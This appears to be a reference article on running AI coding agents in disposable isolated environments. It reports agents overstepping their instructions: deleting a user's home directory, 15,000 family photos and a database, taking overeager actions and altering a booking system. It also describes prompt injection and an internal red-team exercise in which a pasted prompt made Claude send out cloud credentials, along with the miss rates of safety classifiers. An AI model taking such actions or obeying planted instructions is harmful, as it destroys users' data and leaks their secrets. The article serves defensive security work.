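# Disposable isolated environments for running AI agents

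## What is a disposable environment for an AI agent?

A disposable environment for an AI agent is a computer, virtual machine or container that its owner can delete and recreate without losing anything of value. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for executing commands, editing files and using the network. People often use such environments when they leave agents to work alone for hours. In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents a small server, gives an agent full control of it, collects the result and deletes the server.

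In *Claude Code Is All You Need*, Dwyer went through most of those steps in July 2025 with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Dwyer rented a fresh server, gave the agent administrator rights on it, and told it to build a startup and never stop. A short script restarted the agent whenever it stopped. The agent compared business ideas, chose server monitoring, and set up a web server, security certificates and a web application. The product made no sense because it could monitor only the server it ran on, and for about a day the agent kept adding features behind a broken log-in page. Dwyer steered it through a text file and logged in to the server only after six hours without new work. About 100 commits (saved changes to the code) ended up on GitHub, the code-hosting site, before Dwyer switched the agent off. Because the code was on GitHub, deleting the server as well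 would have lost little more than a running demo.

### How an agent runs

A language model produces only text, so an ordinary program, called the harness, has to act on that text for anything to happen on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, which may be hundreds of commands later.

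The commands take effect on the machine where the harness runs them, so that is the machine to make disposable. The model usually runs elsewhere. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026), a paper on the memory that hosted agents use, describes cloud platforms where the harness and its tools run inside the isolated environment while a separate service runs the model.

Deleting the environment therefore does not delete data already sent to the model provider. In Bolin's worked example, the user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness reads the file and sends its text to OpenAI's servers with the next request, then again with later ones, because Codex resends the conversation each time. According to *Sandbox environments*, part of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also sends prompts and the files it reads to the model provider, with or without isolation.

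How long a model provider keeps the data an agent sends depends on the contract. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for what business customers send and receive through its API, the interface that programs use to query the model, unless the law or enforcement of its usage policy requires longer. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes an arrangement in which the company stores nothing after the reply for qualified enterprise accounts, again with exceptions for law and misuse. Under the standard terms, the provider may therefore keep a copy of everything the agent read for a month, even if the developer destroys the server ten minutes after the job.

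### Basic terms

A *virtual machine* (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. The *host* is the machine on which a VM or container runs. In *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, Stapelberg (2026) uses a personal PC as the host and keeps one VM for studying the Emacs text editor and another for a programming library, each with eight virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. Both are *microVMs*, which are VMs with few simulated devices, built to start quickly and use little memory. They are reachable over the network within a few seconds of starting.

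A *container* is lighter still. It is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel, so it is a weaker barrier than a VM. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code that runs on Docker, a widely used container program, and connects to the developer's project folder. A *virtual private server* (VPS) is a VM that a customer rents from a hosting company. ma.ttias.be's *Setting up a remote environment for agentic coding* describes a VPS with two virtual processors and about 8 GB of memory. It was ready in sixty seconds and could handle one agent but not four.

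An *image* is a saved file system from which any number of identical environments can start. A company might give every developer an image with Claude Code and the company's usual compilers installed. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of one environment's state, which its owner can restore if, say, an upgrade goes wrong. It preserves everything in the environment at the time, including anything unwanted. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), a guide to an agent program that users host themselves, points out that a full backup of OpenClaw's directory also captures its access tokens and credentials.

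By default, a coding agent repeatedly stops for a *permission prompt*, a request for a person to approve an action, such as installing a package, before it runs. An *unattended run* is a session in which the agent acts without these prompts, as Dwyer's did. The software developer Simon Willison finds that Claude Code feels like a different product without prompts, because the user can do something else while it works.

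*Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In Microsoft's example, many agents check a shared feed on a schedule, so a single malicious post can reach all of them. An agent's *blast radius* is everything it could damage or leak in the worst case, with or without an attacker. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code ran a mistaken deletion command that included a user's entire home directory and wiped most of the Mac.

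An *egress allowlist* lists the only outside addresses that an environment may contact, such as the model provider and one site for downloading code libraries. A *credential proxy* is a program outside the environment that adds the real key to approved requests, so the agent never holds it. Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code uses one for users' GitHub tokens.

*Production* means the live systems and data that real users depend on. Dwyer lets agents work there too, and an agent moving a job board to a new server deleted a database that was about to go live. A *pull request* is a proposed code change that others can inspect before someone merges it. OpenAI's staff used two public pull requests to adapt Codex for customers who want no data stored. A *staged output* is a change that the agent requests and a separate process checks and carries out. Dwyer's startup project had a crude version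 of this, without the check. The agent wrote announcements for Hacker News and Reddit, and Dwyer posted them by hand, unedited.

### Three properties

An environment is disposable if it is separate from other systems, it holds nothing private, and its owner can recreate it from a written recipe. It can be any kind of machine, rented or not. In its guide, Microsoft asks anyone who insists on trying OpenClaw to meet all three conditions by using a dedicated VM or a separate physical device, accounts and datasets that exist solely for the agent, and regular reinstallation.

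Stapelberg arrived at much the same design out of impatience with approving every command. The agent works in a VM with no access to personal files, and if malware gets in, Stapelberg throws the VM away and starts a new one from a configuration file. The VM still shares folders with the PC, including one with the project and one with Claude Code's settings and login, which the agent needs to reach its model. In practice, people get close to "nothing private" but often still have to leave the login to the model service in the environment.

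An environment can lack any one of these properties and still have the others. Suppose a company copies its customer database into a well-isolated VM that a script can rebuild in minutes. The isolation protects the company's other machines but does very little to protect the customers. According to Anthropic's documentation, any setup that allows outgoing network traffic can leak data that the agent can read. Deleting the VM afterwards will not recover the leaked data.

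Or take a spare laptop with no documents on it, which its owner can wipe and reinstall in an afternoon. If the browser is still logged in to the owner's email and cloud accounts, the laptop is not separate from those accounts, and an agent on it can act in them. Wiping the disk does not unsend an email. (One could also count a saved login as private data, in which case the laptop fails twice.)

The recipe is the easiest property to lose, because nobody notices when it is lost. A rented server may be isolated and hold only public code, but work only because of months of small adjustments that nobody wrote down. The software author Martin Fowler called such a machine a snowflake, in an essay that DZone reprinted, and listed the difficulty of reproducing it first among its problems. The owner of a snowflake therefore has a good reason not to delete it, even when the agent on it starts to behave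 oddly.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that the company first designed with the harness, the session's log and the agent's workspace in a single container. When a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could not simply open a stuck container to debug it, because it often also held user data. Credentials were in the same container as the code the model wrote, so a successful prompt injection could reach them.

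The redesign moved the harness and the log out of the container and put the credentials where generated code could not reach them. The harness could then replace a failed container from a "standard recipe". The median wait for the first output also fell by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use.

### Where the idea came from

Security researchers and server administrators used disposable machines well before there were AI agents to run on them. In June 2010 Higgins reported on Qubes, a forthcoming operating system that could create a VM with no permanent storage to open a single document. Its developer, Joanna Rutkowska, told Dark Reading that the email program stays in a permanent VM, because the user needs the archive and settings, while attachments open in disposable ones.

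Qubes still works this way. Qubes OS's *How to use disposables* gives the example of a user who clicks on a link in an email, and the link opens in a new VM. Malware behind the link infects that VM instead of the mailbox, and the VM is destroyed soon afterwards. The guide also suggests disposables for build systems, which turn source code into finished programs. A build machine used for only one build cannot pass leftover files on to the next.

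*Phoenix Server* (Fowler, 2012) proposes that administrators rebuild servers from scratch to remove configuration drift, the unrecorded changes that build up on a server over its life. Tools that reapply a standard configuration correct only the settings they manage, while a rebuilt server starts without any of the drift. The name, which Fowler credits to his colleague Kornelis Sietsma, refers to the phoenix rising from its ashes.

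*Configuration Synchronization*, on Fowler's website, describes the strictest form of the idea, the immutable server, which nobody changes between its creation and its deletion. The team in Thoughtworks' *Moving to Phoenix Server Pattern* spent several months adopting the approach, then regularly created new servers for its website from a known state and deleted the old ones. *Immutable Server*, also on Fowler's website, warns that the data on a disposable server often needs to be kept, so somebody has to decide beforehand what to store elsewhere. The same applies to agents' environments. In Dwyer's case, the code was kept on GitHub.

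Evaluators adopted disposable environments for agent benchmarks to make measurement fair. They commonly start every task in a fresh container so that files from one attempt cannot affect the next.

Rutkowska worried about malicious files and Fowler about untidy servers. On a machine that runs an agent, these two problems can be hard to tell apart. Microsoft warns that if an attacker gains lasting control of an agent, the only sign may be subtle changes to its configuration, which look like ordinary drift. Its guide therefore tells owners to rebuild immediately when they see something odd, and to reinstall regularly even when they do not.

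## Why do practitioners run agents in environments that hold no private data?

Practitioners could instead run the agent on an ordinary computer and approve its actions one by one, as Claude Code's users did at first. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who can judge what a command would do. Within weeks, the company noticed *approval fatigue*, in which people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts.

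Most of what a coding agent asks for is harmless, so a high approval rate matters less than whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer on a personal laptop. That may explain the low overall rate, but not why the rate fell as the session went on.

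Concern about the risks does not seem to make developers much more careful. Of the roughly 200 developers who answered the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets and 62% about unsafe commands, but the more aware developers did not approve actions more carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm were, if anything, less careful than the rest.

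User review fails partly because approval prompts don't always show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and concludes that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, is among the least informative.

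In 80 of the 105 reports, users had switched off the approval prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. (Some reports involved both problems.) By Anthropic's count in August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. Even a long run of manual approvals is poor evidence of trust, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

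### Reviewers and limits

One of Anthropic's responses to approval fatigue was to add a sandbox that uses security features of macOS and Linux to confine the agent's commands. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. The agent rarely has to ask permission to act within those limits, so the number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

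The company also built auto mode, which replaces the person with a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. Harmless actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project folder, skip the check. A fast filter allows or blocks every other action, erring on the side of blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the classifier checks it again, reasoning before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker's instructions would usually be.

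This reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, but there were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automatic permission systems also let some overreaching actions through when requests were ambiguous.

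A reviewer can also approve exactly what the user asked for and miss a side effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode did this. In one, the user asked for a deployment tool to be run, and the tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database command also deleted three tables. The text of the commands gave little indication of either effect. The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the reviewer what changed, which stopped both.

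A reviewer of this kind makes harm less likely, but limiting what the agent can reach makes some harms impossible. If a password is not in the environment, the agent cannot leak it from there, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions, however capable the model is and however many times the attacker tries. This difference matters more when attackers can try repeatedly. On a benchmark of prompt injections, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

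A sandbox's limits can also fail, since a wrong setting may give the agent more access than the owner intended. This is one reason to keep private data off the whole machine, not just outside the agent's folder. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, recommends sandboxes that run on someone else's computer, because an agent that escapes the sandbox is still not on the user's own computer.

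### Mistakes

Harm can come from the agent's own mistakes, from careless or deceived users, or from attackers. In one mistake that Willison recorded, Claude Code deleted a Mac's home directory. A Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported it on 8 December 2025, and the fullest account is by Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository. It wrote one command to delete three of the project's folders, but also included the shorthand for the user's home directory at the end of the list.

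The deletion took seconds. It removed the user's documents, the settings of every application, the keychain that held the passwords and Claude Code's own login. By the time the user tried to recover the files, the drive had cleared the space they had occupied.

Permission prompts do not reliably prevent an agent from deleting valuable files. In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak, who had not switched the prompts off, reported that Claude Code had deleted every file belonging to his account on a Linux system. A VM does not protect files that are shared with it either. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran inside a VM with access to folders the user chose. In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. He recovered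 them because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

Anthropic's internal log of incidents also contains mistakes with credentials and shared systems. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

Mistakes of this kind can do damage outside the machine where the agent runs. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security advice, drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, and deleting the computer it ran on would not have put the customer back.

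### How rare mistakes add up

There is no good estimate of how often an agent makes a destructive mistake, so these numbers are only an illustration. If the chance is 0.1% per task and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 5,000 tasks is about 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5000), and the expected number is five.

An automatic reviewer lowers these figures but does not make them negligible. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's two tests, which were 83% for overeager actions and 89% for the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers.

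| Protection | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| Reviewer that catches 83% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 57.3% |
| Reviewer that catches 89% | 1.1% | 10.4% | 42.3% |

The reviewer would have to catch about 99.8% of destructive errors to bring the chance of an accident in 5,000 tasks below 1%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions a developer, Martin Emde, who started 2,425 Claude Code sessions in less than a year. A session can contain several tasks, so a small team at that pace would pass 5,000 tasks within months.

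Moving the agent to a disposable server does not change any of these probabilities, but it makes accidents less damaging. Suppose the owner of a wiped laptop spends three working days reinstalling programs and restoring accounts, while the owner of a wiped server spends half an hour recovering. Five accidents would then take up fifteen working days on the laptop and two and a half hours on the server. The laptop's owner would also lose every file that had no copy elsewhere, while the server's owner would lose only the work that the agent had not yet sent out.

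Good backups deal with deletion fairly well but do nothing about leaks. In *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, an economist who writes as paulgp tells fellow researchers to keep their work under version control with a copy on GitHub, so that they can roll back an agent's unwanted changes.

### Deceived users

An attacker can steal private data through an agent by deceiving the user instead of the model. In February 2026, during a controlled internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine steps, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of the runs.

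Training against prompt injection was of little use here because it teaches a model to distrust instructions in web pages and files. These instructions came from the user, whom the model should normally follow. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only the environment could have prevented the leak, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials where Claude could not read them.

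Auto mode has since gained a rule against sending secrets to outside addresses, even at the user's request. To send them anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule covers part of this gap, but it depends on the classifier recognising the leak, and an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. If the agent had run on a server without the employee's cloud credentials, it could not have leaked them from there.

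Users can also cause harm when no one has deceived them, by approving a command they do not understand. This is why Anthropic chose a VM for Cowork. Many Cowork users are office workers who have never used a command line, and the company thought it unreasonable to ask them whether a deletion command was safe.

### The lethal trifecta

Attackers can also reach the agent directly through text that it reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

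- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside

A language model receives the user's request, web pages and file contents as one long sequence, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. For example, an email assistant can read a private inbox, receive messages from anybody and write replies. A stranger could email it a request to forward the owner's password-reset messages, and it might comply.

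Willison recommends never giving one agent all three abilities. He is not satisfied with filters advertised as detecting 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep looking for one in the other 5%. So the owner has to decide which ability the agent can best do without.

Untrusted content is the hardest to give up, because a coding agent that may read only what its owner wrote can use no web pages, no bug reports from strangers and almost no third-party code. Stapelberg has a VM for learning about Emacs, and under that restriction its agent would have nothing to read. The restriction would also rule out paulgp's demonstration, in which a sandboxed agent fetched and summarised nine working papers from a website.

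Willison considers communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system far less useful, and this holds for at least some agents. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the network requests through which stolen data could leave but still lets ChatGPT discuss an uploaded document. Such limits hamper a coding agent more because it needs to download libraries, exchange code with GitHub and contact its model. Stolen data could also leave through any address the owner permits for these purposes. Anthropic had to fix Cowork after outside researchers showed that files could leave through an address the product needs to work.

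Coding agents often do not need private data. Stapelberg cites Willison's trifecta and chooses to remove the private data part. The agent works on public code in those VMs and does not need the personal files on the PC. It can therefore read anything it finds and connect anywhere. A successful attacker would get public code and the Claude login that the agent has to use.

Removing private data also protects against harm unrelated to the trifecta. An agent could not have lost the Mac user's home directory or leaked the credentials in Anthropic's exercise if its environment had never contained them. A network block would not have prevented the loss, and a ban on untrusted web pages would not have prevented the leak.

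Some jobs require private data. An assistant that sorts email has to read the email, and Willison acknowledges that access to private data is one of the most common reasons to give a model tools. The owner of such an agent can't withhold the data, so they have to restrict the agent's communication or accept some risk. Other jobs seem to need private data but can be done with a substitute, such as invented customer records for testing a shop's software.

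Alpert (2025) explains in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that desktop operating systems offer no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank account and the access keys that a developer has left in various places over the years. Separate user accounts would form a boundary, but in practice people do all their work in one. An empty server is less convenient than the laptop, but the owner only has to decide what to put on it, instead of having to remember and hide every secret on the laptop.

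### The case against bothering

Many people have run agents on their own computers for months without losing anything, which is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it feels. If each task had a 0.1% chance of a destructive mistake, 37% of users would still complete 1,000 tasks without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a user needs about 3,000 tasks without an accident, done with models and habits similar to those they will have in the future. A clean record is also little evidence of safety from attackers, who may not have tried yet.

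The true rate may well be much lower than 0.1%, and someone with reliable backups and no important credentials on their laptop could sensibly accept a small chance of losing a weekend to repairs for the sake of convenience. That argument gets weaker as people give agents more access. Anthropic's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and the company observes that better models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

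Inconvenience is a more serious objection. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. The security software that companies run on employees' computers also cannot monitor activity inside a VM, and Anthropic's customers complained about this when they evaluated Cowork. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

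Agents have made VMs easier to set up. Stapelberg found it tedious to configure each new VM and wrote instructions for Claude to do it. Claude now prepares a VM with the right source code and tools in a few minutes, and in Stapelberg's experience it has always done this correctly. Alpert points out that cloud environments also have benefits unrelated to security, since a team can give everyone the same configuration and run several sessions in parallel.

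The best case against isolation is that automatic review has become good enough to make it unnecessary for everyday work. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, against 13.6% for the humans. It blocked 800 that a human had approved, while humans blocked only six that it allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. (Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

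Auto mode did even better against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against an OpenAI model in the July version of Codex with its own automatic reviewer. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and paulgp uses it for daily work.

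Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but still wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison doubts that any reviewer could stop a software package whose instructions for running its tests quietly include a harmful program. The user did ask for the tests, and the command to run them looks like many others. The 720 attempts are also limited evidence, because the evaluators had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one.

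In another, less reassuring test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them, or 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately harder than ordinary use. Still, Anthropic states that auto mode does not eliminate risk, describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production.

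Reviewing an agent's actions adds little protection in an environment that holds nothing valuable, but it is much more useful where the agent must have access to real systems. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of containers) on a computing cluster and from deleting training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors, neither of which disposable storage would have prevented.

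### What the authorities advise

Official advice in 2026 strongly favoured isolation, at first because of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent that takes in text from strangers, downloads add-on code known as skills, and acts with its user's credentials. In February 2026 Microsoft described it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and said it was unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. Microsoft reasoned that an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process something malicious, so owners should prioritise containment and recovery over prevention. It added that for most organisations, the right decision may be not to install OpenClaw at all.

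In March, China's national computer emergency response centre and the Cyberspace Security Association of China told individuals to install OpenClaw only on dedicated devices, VMs or properly isolated containers, and to keep sensitive personal data out of them (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). In May, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) advised individuals against installing the open-source version on devices with sensitive data. It also advised organisations to rebuild a compromised environment from a known-good state, because a restart would leave any planted instructions in the agent's memory.

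The same month, six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published guidance on AI agents in general. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate et al., 2026), recommends that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies, including Anthropic, are less strict. The agencies say these limits are needed because current security practice is immature. Until it improves, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility before efficiency.

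The six agencies also want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as deleting critical records. People consider some requests more carefully than others. In Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presented. A person can think carefully about a few important decisions a day, and this is easier to arrange when the agent does the rest of its work where mistakes do little harm.

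## What does the agent use in place of private data and real credentials?

An agent on an empty server can do little until its owner supplies code, a way to reach the model and, for most jobs, access to a few outside services. Copying all this from a laptop is quickest, but the laptop's credentials usually give access to far more than the job needs. For example, a developer's ordinary GitHub login opens every repository the developer can open, while the agent may only need to fix a bug in one. Practitioners therefore use substitutes, such as separate accounts, keys with fewer permissions, invented records, and placeholders that a program outside the environment exchanges for real keys.

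### What counts as private

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger advised people to keep home directories, SSH keys (which let their holder log in to other computers) and cloud credentials away from agents, advice that Willison endorsed. The same applies to access tokens for GitHub and the model provider, which are often stored in plain text in a project's settings file or in a folder where a command-line tool saved them years ago.

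Other private data does not look like credentials. A browser stores cookies that show a website its user has logged in, so a program that copies them can often get into the account without a password. The shell, where developers type commands, keeps a history that includes any password typed as part of a command. Folders next to the project may contain another client's confidential code. Developers often fill a test database by copying the real one, so a file with "test" in its name may hold the names and addresses of actual customers.

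Merikan (2026), in *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox*, suggests a quick way to check which credentials an agent can reach. The user asks the agent to list every credential it can find in all the directories it can access, not just the project, without printing any credential's value. According to Merikan, the agent usually lists the common security-related environment variables (named settings that programs in the session can read) and a few directories it knows about. The agent can also open almost everything else on the computer, so this list understates the problem.

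Merikan's prompt is flawed because it lets the agent read credential values as long as it does not print them. Any key the agent reads can reach the model provider, even if it never appears in the answer. It is safer to ask only for the names and locations of likely credentials and to forbid the agent to open the files. If the agent opens one anyway, the owner should replace any credentials it contained.

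The audit is most useful inside the new environment, just before the first unattended run, when it should find only the credentials that the owner put there on purpose. Anything else probably came from a copied settings folder. A clean result is weak evidence that no other credentials are present, since the agent may have searched badly. The owner can test the search by planting a fake key in an obscure folder and checking whether the agent finds it. The owner needs to ask about customer records separately, because an agent looking for credentials has no reason to report them.

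### Accounts and keys made for the agent

The simplest substitute is an account that only the agent uses, which Microsoft asks anyone trying OpenClaw to set up. A developer might create a second GitHub account, invite it to one repository and log the agent in to it. The developer can then see in GitHub's records which changes the agent made, and can close the account in an emergency without losing access to anything else. The separate account no longer limits what the agent can reach if the developer gradually invites it to everything they work on.

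Anthropic does something similar for Cowork without a second account. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the VM gets a token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session. Revoking that token leaves the user's own login intact. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, with the user's permissions, but it suspects the answer will be a mixture.

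If the agent needs a key, it should get the most limited one that works for the task. GitHub can issue tokens that work for a single repository and expire on a set date, and a read-only token can't be used to delete anything. A key for a paid service should have a spending limit, so that an agent stuck in a loop overnight, or a thief who copies the key, can cost the owner perhaps $20 rather than as much as the credit card allows. Some providers' budgets only trigger a warning email, so it is worth checking that the limit cuts off the service.

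OpenAI follows the same principle for developers who connect their own machines to its hosted agents. Its *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read any key in the environment. The connection needs a key there, so OpenAI issues one that can only connect an environment, and the more powerful application key stays outside.

Short-lived keys are another option. E2B rents out sandboxes for running agents' code, and its *Workload identity* describes a feature, still in private beta, that gives each sandbox a short-lived token. The token proves the sandbox's identity to one named service, such as Amazon's cloud, which exchanges it for temporary credentials of its own. A thief would have to use the token before it expired, which an automated attack could still do.

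### Invented and masked data

Developers testing a web shop need customers and orders in its database, but these can be invented. A script can generate 10,000 customers from the database's structure (its tables and columns) and do so again each time somebody rebuilds the environment. Invented data is also useful for trying out other people's tools. Anthropic advises its customers to run any tool from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first. One reason is that the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

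Some bugs appear only with real data, because it includes cases that people inventing test data may not think of, such as a one-letter surname, an order placed during the hour when the clocks go back, or a customer with 40,000 orders. But the bug usually depends on some property of the record, not on whose record it is. A person with access to the live system can find the record that causes the bug and write a fictional one with the same property. The agent uses the fictional record to reproduce the bug, and the record can stay in the test data permanently.

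When nobody knows which property matters, the team may want to give the agent a copy of the real database with the identifying parts replaced. Replacing those parts is called *masking*. A masking program might swap every name, email address and card number for a made-up one and leave the dates, amounts and product codes alone. The program has to run outside the agent's environment because it reads the original data.

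Masked records can still identify people, because a combination of harmless-looking columns may single somebody out. Suppose a shop has 50,000 customers, spread evenly over 500 postcodes and 70 years of birth dates. Each customer shares a postcode with 99 others, and the chance that at least one of them has the same birth date is only about 0.4% (1 − (1 − 1/25,567)^99). Postcode and birth date together would single out more than 99% of the customers. Anyone with the masked records who knew a neighbour's birth date could look up what that neighbour had bought.

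Names also turn up in places that a masking program may not check, such as delivery notes, support messages and scanned documents. Stronger masking removes more of these identifying details, but it also removes some of the data that triggers bugs. For example, replacing O'Brien with Smith removes the apostrophe that crashed the search page.

Masked data is still private data, although a leak would probably do less harm. An agent that works with it should have little or no network access. If even that is too risky, a person can run the agent's diagnostic script on the real data, read the output and pass on only the parts the agent needs.

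### How a credential proxy works

A weak key can still do some harm in the wrong hands. With a credential proxy, the real key never enters the environment. Deno Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code in microVMs that Deno launched in February 2026, is a clear example. Deno's *Security* gives the details:

1. The developer creates a sandbox and registers a secret. This consists of a name, the real value and the hosts (internet addresses) that may receive it. For an OpenAI key, the only host would be api.openai.com.
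2. Deno starts the sandbox with an environment variable of that name. The variable contains a placeholder, a long meaningless string that starts with DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER.
3. The agent's code reads the variable and puts the placeholder in its request to OpenAI, exactly as it would a real key.
4. The request leaves through Deno's proxy, which compares its destination with the hosts registered for that secret. If they match, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.
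5. OpenAI receives an ordinary request and answers it.

If an attacker tricks the agent into sending the placeholder to some other site, the proxy does not replace it with the real key, and the attacker gets a worthless string. Willison called this his favourite feature of the product and noted that the hosting company Fly has a similar program. But the placeholder protects only the key. A Deno sandbox can contact any address by default, so the agent can still send files out unless the developer sets an allowlist.

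Deno Sandbox will not last much longer. Deno's team announced on 9 October 2026 that it was joining Cloudflare, and Deno planned to keep the hosting platform behind the sandbox running for another six months. Several other companies use the same idea.

Programs normally encrypt their requests so that only the destination can read them, which would stop a proxy in between from finding the placeholder in the fourth step. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes how the company avoids this problem. It creates a separate certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that programs use to recognise genuine sites) for each sandbox and sets the sandbox to trust it. The proxy can then decrypt the request, add the key and send it on over a new encrypted connection.

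This means the proxy can read everything the agent sends through it, so the owner has to trust whoever runs the proxy. Some programs also fail behind a proxy. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the documentation for Claude Code's hosted sessions, mentions known problems with Bun, a tool that downloads JavaScript libraries.

### Cloudflare, OpenAI and Claude Code

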